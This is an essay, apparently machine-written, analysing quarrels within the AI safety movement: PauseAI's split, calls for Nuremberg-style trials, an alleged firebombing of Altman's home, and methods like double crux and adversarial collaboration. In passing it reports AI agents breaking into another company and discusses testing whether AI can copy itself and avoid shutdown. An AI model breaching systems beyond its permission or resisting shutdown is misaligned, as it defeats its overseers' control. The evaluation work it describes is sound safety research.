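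Shapira thought the idea was half-baked. He said that if lawmakers see the danger, they should ban the work and punish later violations, and if they don't, retroactive punishment won't save anyone.

On LessWrong, a defender of trials wrote that calling for one means asking the state to examine whether punishment is appropriate and accepting its answer. Someone asked what should happen if the court found that the companies had made the world safer than it would otherwise have been. The defender said everyone should accept that finding, and should also respect the result if a court convicted the defender for opposing the companies.

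That is a real commitment to law, and it goes well beyond Elmore's essay, which has already reached a likely verdict. The objection that Nuremberg punished people under new laws is only partly right. The tribunal also tried the defendants for war crimes, which earlier treaties had covered, contrary to Elmore's statement to Shapira that the Nazis hadn't broken any laws and a LessWrong commenter's claim that the trials invented all the crimes. It convicted 19 of the 22 defendants in the main trial, 16 of them of war crimes, and sentenced 12 to death, so another commenter's claim that almost everyone was acquitted is wrong.

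The main defender of trials preferred charging AI developers with reckless endangerment. A court would then have to decide whether the risk was justifiable. It would hear evidence and cross-examination on the argument about Chinese and American competitors, which Elmore dismisses as an excuse.

The objection that opponents with no way out will fight hardest matters most for people who are still deciding what to do. Suppose an employee values staying at the company at 10 points and avoiding prison at 100, and believes a pause followed by trials has probability q. If prosecutors would charge everyone who had ever worked there, the average value of staying is 10 − 100q and the average value of leaving now is −100q. The employee does better by staying whatever q is, and also has a strong reason to prevent the pause.

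If people who leave now are safe from prosecution, leaving is worth 0, and the employee should leave when q is above 10%. The numbers are invented, but the difference doesn't depend on them. A threat can get people to quit only if quitting protects them. Elmore's remarks about leaving and cooperating offer something like this protection, but the essay doesn't, so its readers could easily conclude that it is already too late for them.

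Elmore can't guarantee the protection any more than she can guarantee the trials. One critic allowed that punishment makes sense if there was a commitment to it before the offence, and Elmore might say that she is giving that warning now. But a campaigner can't bind a future court, so employees will probably put q very low and notice mainly the comparison with Nazis. A statute with a starting date, which is close to what Shapira proposed, would be a far more believable threat and leave an obvious way out.

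A defender of trials said a fair trial was itself a reasonable way out for the accused, who might win. That would reassure someone who trusted the court, but few people who had heard it compared to Nuremberg, where the winners of a war judged the losers.

Elmore has never called for anyone to attack AI staff, but the accusation that she encourages violence gained force after an attack on Sam Altman's home. Transformer reported that somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house on 10 April 2026, and that police reportedly found a list of other AI executives' names and home addresses in the suspect's backpack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI safety groups, blamed PauseAI's rhetoric. Elmore told Shapira that Weiss-Blatt had also falsely portrayed her as a revolutionary, and that this could inspire someone to hurt her. She said she had received some frightening comments.

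She was right that a false accusation against a named person can put them in danger. This is also a reason for her to be especially sure of her facts when she names individual AI employees in her posts. It doesn't apply in the same way to a proposal for new laws, which names nobody.

Introducing a later episode, Shapira reported his "increasing agreement" with her case for sending AI company employees to jail. This is the best example of a harsh speaker changing what an ally is willing to say. But between her essay and that episode, OpenAI published its report on how its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning, so her essay may not have been what persuaded him.

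## What the quarrels do to public discussion

Shapira already shared most of Elmore's aims when he came to agree with her view on jail. Critics of the quarrels worry more about people who don't share those aims, such as AI researchers, officials and members of the public who have barely thought about AI risk. They claim that hostility puts these people off, or gives them a feud to talk about instead of the danger. Others think the field's politeness has done more damage. Hardly anyone has measured either effect, so both sides rely on personal experience. The closest studies are about other subjects.

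### AI researchers

One commenter under *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* warned that calling AI researchers evil repels them, and thought LessWrong had become so radical that its members were "probably not averse to killing them for disagreeing". Critch's post appeared a month before somebody attacked Sam Altman's home.

The commenter who refused any compromise with AI developers replied that it was insane to ask people to rank their own survival below researchers' feelings. Another participant answered that caring about those feelings could help people survive. This participant argued that people resist being told how to feel when the evidence they can see doesn't justify it, so calling researchers murderers without first convincing them of the danger makes them harder to stop. The uncompromising commenter wasn't trying to persuade researchers. They wrote that companies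 can always find somebody else to do the work for an eight-figure sum, so a resignation delays AI only by the difference in skill between the person who leaves and the replacement.

That calculation counts only a researcher's labour. Anthropic could replace Jacob Coxon, but by Elmore's account his public resignation made congressional offices far more receptive to her volunteers. PauseAI says that its chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers spent years in the industry before they quit. Researchers who change their minds can therefore help a campaign much more than the loss of their labour alone would.

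It is harder to establish whether harsh words keep academics away. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until recently most academics dismissed people who worked on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compares the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Neither describes an insult. Academics were already keeping their distance before the quarrels of 2023, and they have since become more receptive to safety research as the idea of very powerful AI has become more familiar.

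Many researchers may also not know the arguments. In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. The sample was small, and people who worry about a subject are more likely to read about it, but the result suggests that not knowing the arguments keeps some researchers away.

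### The "doomer" stereotype

Alexander thinks that MIRI and pause campaigners have given outsiders an unattractive picture of "doomers", and that company leaders try not to fit it. He suggested that Dario Amodei's writing sometimes swings between alarm and reassurance because Amodei wants to sound serious but also to show that he isn't one of "those MIRI people". Shlegeris answered that Amodei's audience had never heard of MIRI. Alexander conceded that Amodei was being a bit unfair, but still thought the stereotype came partly from things MIRI and PauseAI had actually done.

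Even campaigners for a pause avoid the label "doomer". After the attacks on Altman's home, PauseAI wrote, "We are not so-called doomers", because it considers a pause entirely achievable. Some prominent sympathisers also avoid PauseAI. Fournes, replying to someone who had compared a PauseAI statement with one from the Future of Life Institute, said that people like Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent AI scientists, deliberately keep some distance to protect a middle-ground position. He also pointed out that the institute spent $17 million in 2024, so PauseAI's shorter list of famous names may only reflect its smaller network.

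Fournes was describing distance from advocacy, though, and a scientist who advises governments might keep that distance even from a polite campaign. Opponents also use "doomer" for anyone who predicts extinction, however politely, so better manners would remove only part of the stereotype.

The general public has probably seen very little of the quarrels. If each of the roughly 100,000 views of MacAskill's review had come from a different American adult, it would have reached about one in 2,600 of them. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, 64% of American adults thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Public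 concern has stayed high through the worst of the quarrels, but it might have grown further without them.

Neither organisation's poll measured whether people had heard of PauseAI or MIRI, and neither side of this argument has cited a poll from 2025 or 2026 that did. The figures favour Shlegeris on the general public, but Alexander could still be right about investors, engineers and officials, who are far more likely to have met the people he was complaining about.

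### Sympathisers who hold back

The best direct evidence that acrimony reduces support for the field comes from commenters who said they avoided PauseAI because of Elmore's posts. But they were commenting under an announcement that criticised her, where people she had attracted had less reason to write.

Some readers of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* worried about a different group of allies. One praised Elmore for pressing people to pick a side, which this reader considered essential. Another feared that a test of whether someone opposes extinction would drive away people who don't believe in that risk but might support a pause because they fear mass unemployment, surveillance or concentrated power. A third guessed that the movement wasn't combative enough, but thought boycotts and lawsuits would put off fewer onlookers than Elmore's posts had. This reader favoured combative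 tactics mainly because they show people that campaigners believe their own warnings, which a lawsuit does without insulting anyone's character.

Research on political parties and science suggests how outsiders react to visible divisions. Zachary Greene and Matthias Haber found in 2015 that voters thought worse of parties they saw as divided, although people who dislike a party may also be more likely to notice its splits. In 2020 Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed 48 studies of how audiences respond to scientific uncertainty. Error ranges and probabilities did no harm, while disagreement among experts often reduced belief or trust.

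Other researchers have studied the effects of disagreement and rudeness separately. In laboratory experiments published in 2005, Diana Mutz and Byron Reeves showed viewers a polite or a rude debate between actors playing rival candidates, whose positions were the same in both versions. Viewers of the rude version found it more entertaining but trusted politicians less afterwards. Rasmus Skytte later found in survey experiments that incivility between parties lowered political trust, whereas wider policy differences did not. If the same is true of AI safety organisations, MIRI and Coefficient Giving could disagree openly about a pause without losing much trust, and would lose it mainly by being rude to each other.

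Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether quarrels among AI safety advocates affect public support for their proposals. A researcher could give two groups the same case for a pause, show one group a bitter exchange between supporters of the pause and the other a civil one, and ask both whether they would sign a petition.

### Safety staff at the companies

The commenter who objected to Elmore's Nuremberg essay thought pause campaigners would lose the help of safety researchers inside AI companies if they threatened trials. They saw a very big difference between telling a researcher to quit and threatening a trial, and thought PauseAI could renounce the threat without wanting to negotiate with Sam Altman.

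Another participant supported this with an example from the nuclear age. Physicists who had worked on nuclear weapons helped to bring about test bans and non-proliferation agreements, and their community was small enough for individual changes of mind to matter. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 and later helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. Campaigners who treated every weapons physicist as impossible to persuade might have lost his support.

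Alexander made a similar argument about Amodei, whom he considers a possible negotiating partner. He wrote that events might make Amodei a full ally, but that advocates might alienate him first and make him a true enemy.

None of these people named a withheld paper or a cancelled meeting. Campaigners can also use evidence from inside the companies without anyone's cooperation. PauseAI's response to the attacks quotes Anthropic calling the pace of development alarming, and an open letter in which employees of three companies warned about a lack of safety oversight. Private help, such as explaining a result to a congressional aide, would be easier to lose, and its loss would leave no public trace.

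Elmore and her defenders would add that cooperation can do harm too. A participant in the Nuremberg argument asked the main defender of trials whether, after the recent failures of AI systems, they regretted discouraging safety-minded people from joining the companies. The participant was assuming that more such people would have prevented the failures. Someone who thinks safety staff mainly make the companies look responsible would conclude that discouraging them was right.

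### A longer quarrel with AI ethics researchers

People have also complained that the subject itself got lost in the field's quarrel with AI ethics researchers. These researchers study harms that AI already does, including discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and some of them have attacked AI safety for years. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. *How to respond to the recent condemnations of the rationalist community* quotes a tweet accusing this "bundle" of amassing power and money through "various cults", and complains that such critics showed no interest in the arguments about existential risk.

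In March 2023 Gebru, Emily Bender and two other ethics researchers answered the Future of Life Institute's open letter. They argued that it ignored present harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power, and that talk of hypothetical powerful minds distracts people from what companies are doing now. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for AI-generated material.

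One Effective Altruism Forum writer noticed that safety researchers were mostly neutral or positive about AI ethics, so the hostility looked one-sided. But the writer added that ethics researchers were also hearing from unfair critics elsewhere in machine learning, popular writers close to AI safety and vicious anonymous trolls. An ethics researcher attacked by all of them could reasonably think that safety researchers were taking part. Bensinger and Alexander made similar mistakes when each blamed a group for what some of its members, or people close to it, had said.

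Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025, and found that over 80% of collaborations took place within one of the two fields. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. If a few of the people who wrote them stopped working across the divide, the fields would have much less contact.

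The quarrel can't explain all of this separation. Researchers mostly write papers with people who study the same problem, and someone who measures bias in hiring software may have no reason to work with someone who studies deception by future systems. Roytburg and Miller could test the effect of hostility better by tracking pairs of authors who had worked together before a public dispute. The same method could show whether researchers close to MIRI and Coefficient Giving still write together.

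The two fields spent years accusing each other over whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, a question that a survey could partly answer. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still worried them more. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test whether attention to catastrophe diverts money or ministers' time, so the distraction argument may hold for those.

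Internal quarrels can also draw attention away from AI safety. Many readers discussing PauseAI's email argued about whether a trial is violence and how many defendants the Nuremberg tribunal had acquitted, and there was much less discussion of how to win a pause. But these readers were mostly insiders who had come to discuss a split, and they may have spent the rest of the day on other work. The loss is greater when journalists have only one article in which to describe the movement.

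### After the attack on Altman's home

Goldman reported in Fortune that the 20-year-old man accused of trying to firebomb Altman's house in April 2026 also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. His motives are for the courts to determine. One December 2025 post linked to him on PauseAI's Discord server reads, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

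PauseAI said that he had joined the server two years earlier and that none of his 34 messages contained an explicit call to violence. Stop AI, a separate group that blockades and protests at AI companies, said he had also joined its public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Somebody told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting there. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

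Weiss-Blatt, the critic who blamed PauseAI's rhetoric, told Goldman that "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" can become radicals without anyone calling for violence. She said Yudkowsky keeps insisting that extinction is imminent. She also pointed to a 2024 documentary in which, she said, Elmore urges activists to grasp how little time is left, though she accepted that Elmore never advocates violence.

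Elmore said that she was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and that people were smearing her by linking her to it. The Discord server was global and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organising, and she saw no reason to think the man had much to do with her group. She said the group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messages to avoid association with extreme views.

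Elmore could also point to an earlier break with Stop AI's two founders, who had once belonged to PauseAI. She told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to engage in illegal civil disobedience. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that one of the founders had threatened to murder people at its offices. Stop AI says it removed both men that year. Public splits can be useful, since Elmore's account would be less credible if she had kept quiet and stayed on good terms with the founders.

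Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping together people who want to destroy technology and people who want regulation or a pause. He argued that ignoring their concerns can breed resentment. He said the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Goldman quoted no AI company on whether the advocates bore any responsibility. Her headline called PauseAI and Stop AI "anti-AI groups", although PauseAI says it isn't against technology.

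Weiss-Blatt was criticising how frightening the warnings are, and neither politeness nor PauseAI's rule about character would change that. A polite prediction that everyone will soon die may frighten a lonely young person as much as a rude prediction would. Advocates who believe the prediction can't soften it much without misleading people, but they have more control over what they suggest frightened people do. PauseAI's answer was similar. It acknowledged that some people feel desperate and have lost faith in democracy, which at worst can lead to violence, and said it therefore offers them hope and peaceful ways to act. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made nonviolent organising more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

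One man's alleged crime can't settle whether apocalyptic language causes violence. Investigators would need to know what he read and believed, and even then, other people read the same things and responded by writing to their representatives. Personal attacks carry a more specific risk, as Elmore said of Weiss-Blatt's portrayal of her. PauseAI, however, said it avoids such attacks because it considers them unethical, whether or not they would help its cause.

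### The harm that politeness may do

The reader who asked Yudkowsky whether he endorsed PauseAI's rule about character was Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo called the rule one of the key mistakes that had let others capture the AI safety movement, and said he had described this in an earlier post. That post was almost certainly *What just happened?*, a history of how people who joined AI companies to make AI safe helped make it powerful.

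Ngo argues that researchers increasingly justified projects by their expected effects on the world, though it is easy to imagine a future in which almost any project helps. Someone who wanted to build a stronger model could say that safety research needed one, or that a worse company would otherwise build it. At the same time, Ngo argues, the community was extremely afraid to criticise powerful people publicly, and its norms favoured treating bad arguments as honest mistakes. Many people may have had private doubts, but as a group they never worked out who was fooling themselves or lying.

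One of Ngo's examples is Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards those they prefer. Ngo thinks this work did much to make ChatGPT possible, which Christiano disputes. Ngo believes Christiano opposed OpenAI's strategy of building ever larger models, but he found no public criticism of the company from Christiano's time there, only an endorsement of its safety team. Outsiders who trusted Christiano's judgement could therefore take his presence as support for a plan he disagreed with.

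In another example, Ngo remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would make AI safer by reducing the "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could let AI leap ahead suddenly. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the world's computing power, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Ngo writes that he had previously flinched from this possibility, and that he once voted strongly against another member's post because he feared it would alienate OpenAI. He describes his past self as sycophantic.

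Others have described the same habit. A commenter on PauseAI's email who had spent much of their life in elite institutions wrote that colleagues at large technology companies would say over lunch how much they hated what their employer did, then go back to work half an hour later. The commenter added that anyone who objected more seriously met awkward silence and lost goodwill. Another LessWrong member thought that rationalists spare AI developers because they see the developers as part of their own tribe, and may count them as friends, housemates or neighbours.

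When people keep their suspicions to themselves, a group can miss strong evidence of dishonesty. Suppose ten people each think there is a 10% chance that a company's leader is dishonest. Each then sees a different incident that is twice as likely if the leader is dishonest as if the leader is honest. Each now puts the chance at about 18%, which hardly seems enough to justify a public accusation. If all ten described what they had seen, everyone's estimate should rise to about 99%.

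The same calculation shows how public accusations mislead. If all ten people had heard about one incident from the same friend, the probability that the leader is dishonest would still be 18%, however many of them posted about it. Suppose instead that five of them saw suspicious incidents and the other five saw the leader keep an awkward promise, which a dishonest leader is half as likely to do. The evidence then cancels out and the probability is 10%, but readers of a forum where only the accusers post would arrive at 78%. Ngo admits that people turn against Altman more strongly than the concrete evidence seems to warrant. He attributes this to Altman's unusually sincere manner, which makes discovering a lie more shocking, but an outsider can't easily tell whether that is the cause or whether people are reacting to each other's accusations.

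Ngo is probably right that the field was too trusting, but it is less clear that a taboo on judging character was the cause. He lists other influences, and says the appeal of money, prestige and closeness to power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Employees in any field seldom criticise their employer in public, so Christiano might have stayed silent even if criticising people's character had been more accepted. There was also some criticism of OpenAI in its early days, including from Alexander.

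Ngo's idea of capture is partly political, because he thinks the companies' safety work came to include enforcing progressive opinions. He considers three of the six kinds of harmful output listed in an early Anthropic paper plainly ideological, including reinforcing social biases. Ethics researchers would call biased output one of the real harms of AI, so here he disagrees with them about values, and being more suspicious of people's characters wouldn't settle who is right.

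PauseAI's rule would still allow most of Ngo's history, which mostly reports what people built, what reasons they gave and what they did later. It would also let anyone report a contradiction between Altman's argument and his chip plans. But it would stop an organisation from concluding that Altman can't be trusted, and readers need that conclusion when he next makes a promise. A commenter on PauseAI's email proposed a better remedy for careless accusations. The commenter wrote that if someone kept exaggerating the dangers of today's AI, people would ask for accurate statements about risk rather than ban dramatic ones, and that they should ask for the same accuracy in claims about character.

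Ngo's own post comes close to that standard. He accuses Altman of lying and says what changed his mind. He credits Christiano with recording his thinking in enough detail for others to criticise it. He also says that alignment researchers think about their effect on the world more earnestly than any other community of similar size, and that he holds them to account because he expects more of them.

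## What people in the field have proposed

Ngo reported what Altman had said and done, so readers could check whether the evidence supported Ngo's accusation. Several proposals would make this kind of criticism more common. Others are meant to calm existing quarrels, settle the underlying disagreements, or get rivals to cooperate despite them. Few of these proposals have been properly tested.

### Wording a criticism

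The easiest proposals to adopt concern how people word the criticism that starts a dispute. Alexander and Shlegeris both asked Bensinger to name the people he meant. A named person can reply, and readers can look up what that person said. Bensinger's case became stronger when he quoted what Amodei had told lawmakers. But naming people can expose them to harassment, and after the attack on Altman's home, a campaigner has good reason not to accuse a junior employee by name of endangering everyone. That objection is much weaker when the target is a chief executive speaking in public.

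Habryka advised warning readers when a summary isn't one that the people it describes would accept. MIRI has a similar rule for its staff. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a new employee explained that the institute avoids euphemisms, doesn't say things it doesn't believe, labels its conjectures, and wants to sound "exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants (and no more)". Bensinger was posting for himself in April 2026, but a label like this would have told readers that the three views were his own account of other people's thinking. It would not have shown how far his account departed from what those people say, and a screenshot can leave the label out.

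A third suggestion is to criticise what people do without telling them what kind of person they are. In the thread under *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a participant advised critics not to try to change how a person sees themselves (their "identity slot") or how others see them. The participant feared that people who accept a bad label will live up to it. They also thought "manslaughterer" was more accurate and less inflammatory than "murderer" for people who don't intend to kill.

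Some experiments suggest that identity words can have the opposite effect. In 2013 Christopher Bryan, Gabrielle Adams and Benoît Monin gave people a chance to claim money dishonestly, and those told not to be "a cheater" cheated less than those told not to cheat. But these people could avoid the label by behaving well, whereas an engineer who has spent three years at an AI company can't avoid a label based on having worked there. Similar wording also failed to raise turnout in a large 2016 field experiment on voting, so neither side should rely much on this research.

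Even when critics accept these rules, they may not follow them. Bensinger published the three views some months after accepting, over MacAskill's review, that he should have asked questions first. Shlegeris proposed asking an AI model whether a summary is faithful. This check takes a minute and doesn't require the writer to remember to be fair, but Habryka's search through Cotra's writings shows that the answer can depend heavily on the wording of the question.

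### What bystanders can say

Critch hoped that other people would speak up when somebody promotes enmity, and he drafted replies for them. They could reply that talking this way about AI isn't helpful because it pushes people and groups towards bad outcomes, that a remark sounds more like promoting a conflict than trying to resolve it, or that there are better ways to address the conflict.

He expected critics to call this tone policing, which means objecting to how something is said to avoid or suppress what is said. He answered that real policing involves a threat of force, while his bystander threatens nobody and is only "tone moderating" or "tone dampening". He accepted that a bystander can make things worse by adding to the threats or hostility already in the conversation.

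This answer takes the word "policing" too literally, since people who complain of tone policing seldom fear force. They usually mean that somebody has changed the subject from what they said to how they said it. All three of Critch's replies do that, and none addresses whether the accusation is true. If Alice has warned a group about a real enemy, the replies give her no reason to think she was mistaken.

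The distinction also depends on who is speaking. A gentle remark from a stranger carries no threat, but the same remark from someone who decides on grants may sound like one, even if the speaker doesn't intend it. On X, a mild public reply also counts as engagement, and predicted replies raise a post's ranking. A private message avoids that problem, but other readers don't see the objection.

Someone in the thread asked for links to cases where such moderation had worked in AI, so that they could celebrate the role models, which suggests that no example was well known. A month later, Shlegeris's intervention led Bensinger and Alexander to withdraw parts of what they had written, but he did it very differently, by going through the claims one at a time, saying which were false and explaining how he knew. He was also harsher than Critch would have liked. He probably succeeded more because he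 knew the people involved and they respected him than because of his tone.

A bystander who lacks his knowledge can still ask who the writer means and what those people said. Both questions are about whether the accusation is true, and the writer can answer them without backing down.

### What organisations should leave to individuals

The commenter who wanted organisations to publish observations and leave judgements of character to individuals cited changes to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as an example. Semafor reported in February 2026 (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

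PauseAI could publish the old and new wording of Anthropic's policy side by side, with dates. Bensinger could then say under his own name that Anthropic had lied about whether the policy was binding. An Anthropic employee could answer that the company had always been free to revise it, and that a pause by one company does little if its rivals carry on. Readers could accept PauseAI's account without taking either side, and PauseAI would have nothing to retract if Bensinger's judgement turned out to be unfair.

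Muehlhauser's colleague did something like this with the list of Open Philanthropy's criticisms of AI companies, and the reader who queried an entry didn't have to question anyone's honesty. The Future of Life Institute goes further in its AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices. The grades are judgements, but they concern conduct, and readers can see the criteria.

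The main objection is that choosing which observations to publish is also a judgement. An organisation that lists only the promises a company has broken will lead readers to distrust the company without saying that it is dishonest. It would also need to list the promises kept, which campaigners have little reason to do. The separation also works poorly in an organisation whose director is its public voice. Elmore regards her judgements of individuals as the position of PauseAI US, so under the rule she would have had to stop making them or let somebody else speak for the group.

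Separate names would help outsiders to tell organisations apart. One commenter on PauseAI's email hoped the break would help the two groups get along, because organisations that look the same become harder to keep apart as they grow. Nobody has tried renaming PauseAI, which would have to give up a name it has spent three years making known. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, but people in these disputes were still writing "Open Phil" months later, as in Bensinger's label. A new name for PauseAI would therefore probably not separate the two groups in people's minds very quickly.

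### Finding what a disagreement turns on

Better manners would not resolve disagreements about strategy. The rationalist community's best-known method for tackling these is double crux. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught reasoning at workshops, developed it, and Duncan Sabien described it on LessWrong. A crux is a claim that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both. They look for one together, then investigate it instead of arguing about their conclusions.

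For example, one person might support a modest law on AI testing while another opposes it because they want a halt to AI development. The supporter thinks that passing small laws makes politicians readier to pass bigger ones, while the opponent thinks that politicians who have passed a small law will consider the problem solved. If each would change their mind about the law on learning that the other was right about politicians, that question is a double crux. They could then look at what legislators who voted for a modest AI law did when a stronger one came up.

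It helps to know what kind of disagreement one is having. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, takes arguments about AI risk from conversations on the Lex Fridman Podcast and divides their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The same categories fit the quarrel that Leahy and Gabe started in 2023. Whether silence can be a lie is a question of definition, and how many supporters of scaling policies privately wanted a halt is a question of fact. Whether the policies made a halt less likely is a causal question, and whether people owe the public their full opinion is a moral one. The replies focused on the definition, which was probably the least important of the four.

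Most of the evidence that double crux works comes from people who teach or practise it. Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in effective altruism, argued in 2017 that thoughtful people rarely have a single crux for an important belief, because they hold it for many reasons and losing one changes their mind only slightly. The method also depends on both people wanting to find out what is true. Someone who expects the other side to exploit any concession has little reason to say which of their beliefs matters most.

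Longer written dialogues give participants room to explain their many reasons. In late 2021, MIRI published a series of conversations in which Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI with other researchers, including Ngo and Christiano. Much of it took place in a text chat, and Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the discussions between Yudkowsky and Ngo. Ngo later discussed these exchanges, which were about how hard it will be to align AI, with Filan (2022) in the podcast episode *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*.

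Yudkowsky expected AI to advance in more sudden jumps than Christiano did. They did not come to agree, but they found a question to test their views. Christiano gave an 8% probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores.

An AI winning gold was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. An observer who had thought the two equally credible on this subject should now give Yudkowsky about two-thirds of their confidence. Had no AI won gold, Christiano's share would have risen only to about 52%, because both men had expected that outcome. This is weak evidence in a dispute that took tens of thousands of words to set out, but neither man can change his forecast afterwards, and readers can use the result without judging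 either man's character.

In October 2023, LessWrong added a dialogue feature in which two users take turns writing on one page, so each reply stays beside the remark it answers. This would have kept Bensinger's answer with the question that prompted it. The main obstacle is finding two people willing to spend the time, particularly after one has insulted the other. Few people outside the field will read the result.

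### An experiment in adversarial collaboration

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. They agree beforehand what to measure, so neither side can easily dismiss the result. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed one between a leading AI safety researcher and someone who thinks the existential risk is small. The writer thought that two people working in good faith could devise experiments and discussions that would bring them closer to agreement.

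Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, published on 11 March 2024, describes a larger version of this idea. The institute, whose researchers include the forecasting expert Philip Tetlock, ran the project in April and May 2023. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse so severe that humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

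Eleven participants were sceptics. Nine were superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and people in effective altruism had recommended. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. The organisers asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change each side's estimate of the risk.

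| Median estimate | Worried participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

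The worried participants' median estimate started at 250 times the sceptics' and ended at about 167 times. The discussion contributed little even to this change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because AI risk had begun getting attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The crux most likely to bring the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Finding no such abilities would reassure the worried participants somewhat, while finding them would persuade sceptics more than any theoretical argument had.

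It may seem odd that such an important question would close only 5% of the gap. The institute gives an example of what a good crux looks like for someone who puts the risk at 25%. The event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the person's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. These average out at the original figure:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

So the event could change this person's estimate dramatically, but four times out of five it won't happen and the estimate will barely move. The institute rates a question like this as roughly 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. It also points out that no single question is likely to settle a large disagreement, because people who knew of one would already disagree less. This supports Lewis's objection to double crux.

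The participants could summarise the other side's arguments well enough that they would probably have passed an ideological Turing test. They still disagreed, partly because the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the worried participants reasoned from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Better summaries may therefore make disputes fairer but no shorter. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. If advocates are also influenced by their peers, a good argument put to one member of a camp will persuade less than it should.

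The experiment did not reproduce what makes the public quarrels bitter. The institute did not name the people it quoted, nobody was performing for followers, and the subject was a probability, not whether anyone had lied or sold out. The summary does not report whether participants trusted each other more afterwards. One commenter found the focus on extinction misleading and thought AI was perhaps five times as likely to cause an extremely bad outcome as to cause extinction. The commenter's estimates were otherwise similar to the worried group's.

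Research in other fields gives more reason for optimism. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports the experiences of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, but conflicts were generally minor. About a third reported that someone had changed their beliefs. More often, people came to understand the problem more fully without abandoning their theory. But the researchers had contacted 87 people, and those who replied had all finished or nearly finished their projects. People who quit might have been less positive. Tetlock has also long promoted the method.

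The closest thing to a successor about AI is a November 2025 article that several *AI 2027* writers published with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier technologies. The article lists points they agreed on, for instance that AI alignment was an unsolved problem and that governments should learn to track what AI companies are doing. They did not try to measure whether anyone's estimates changed.

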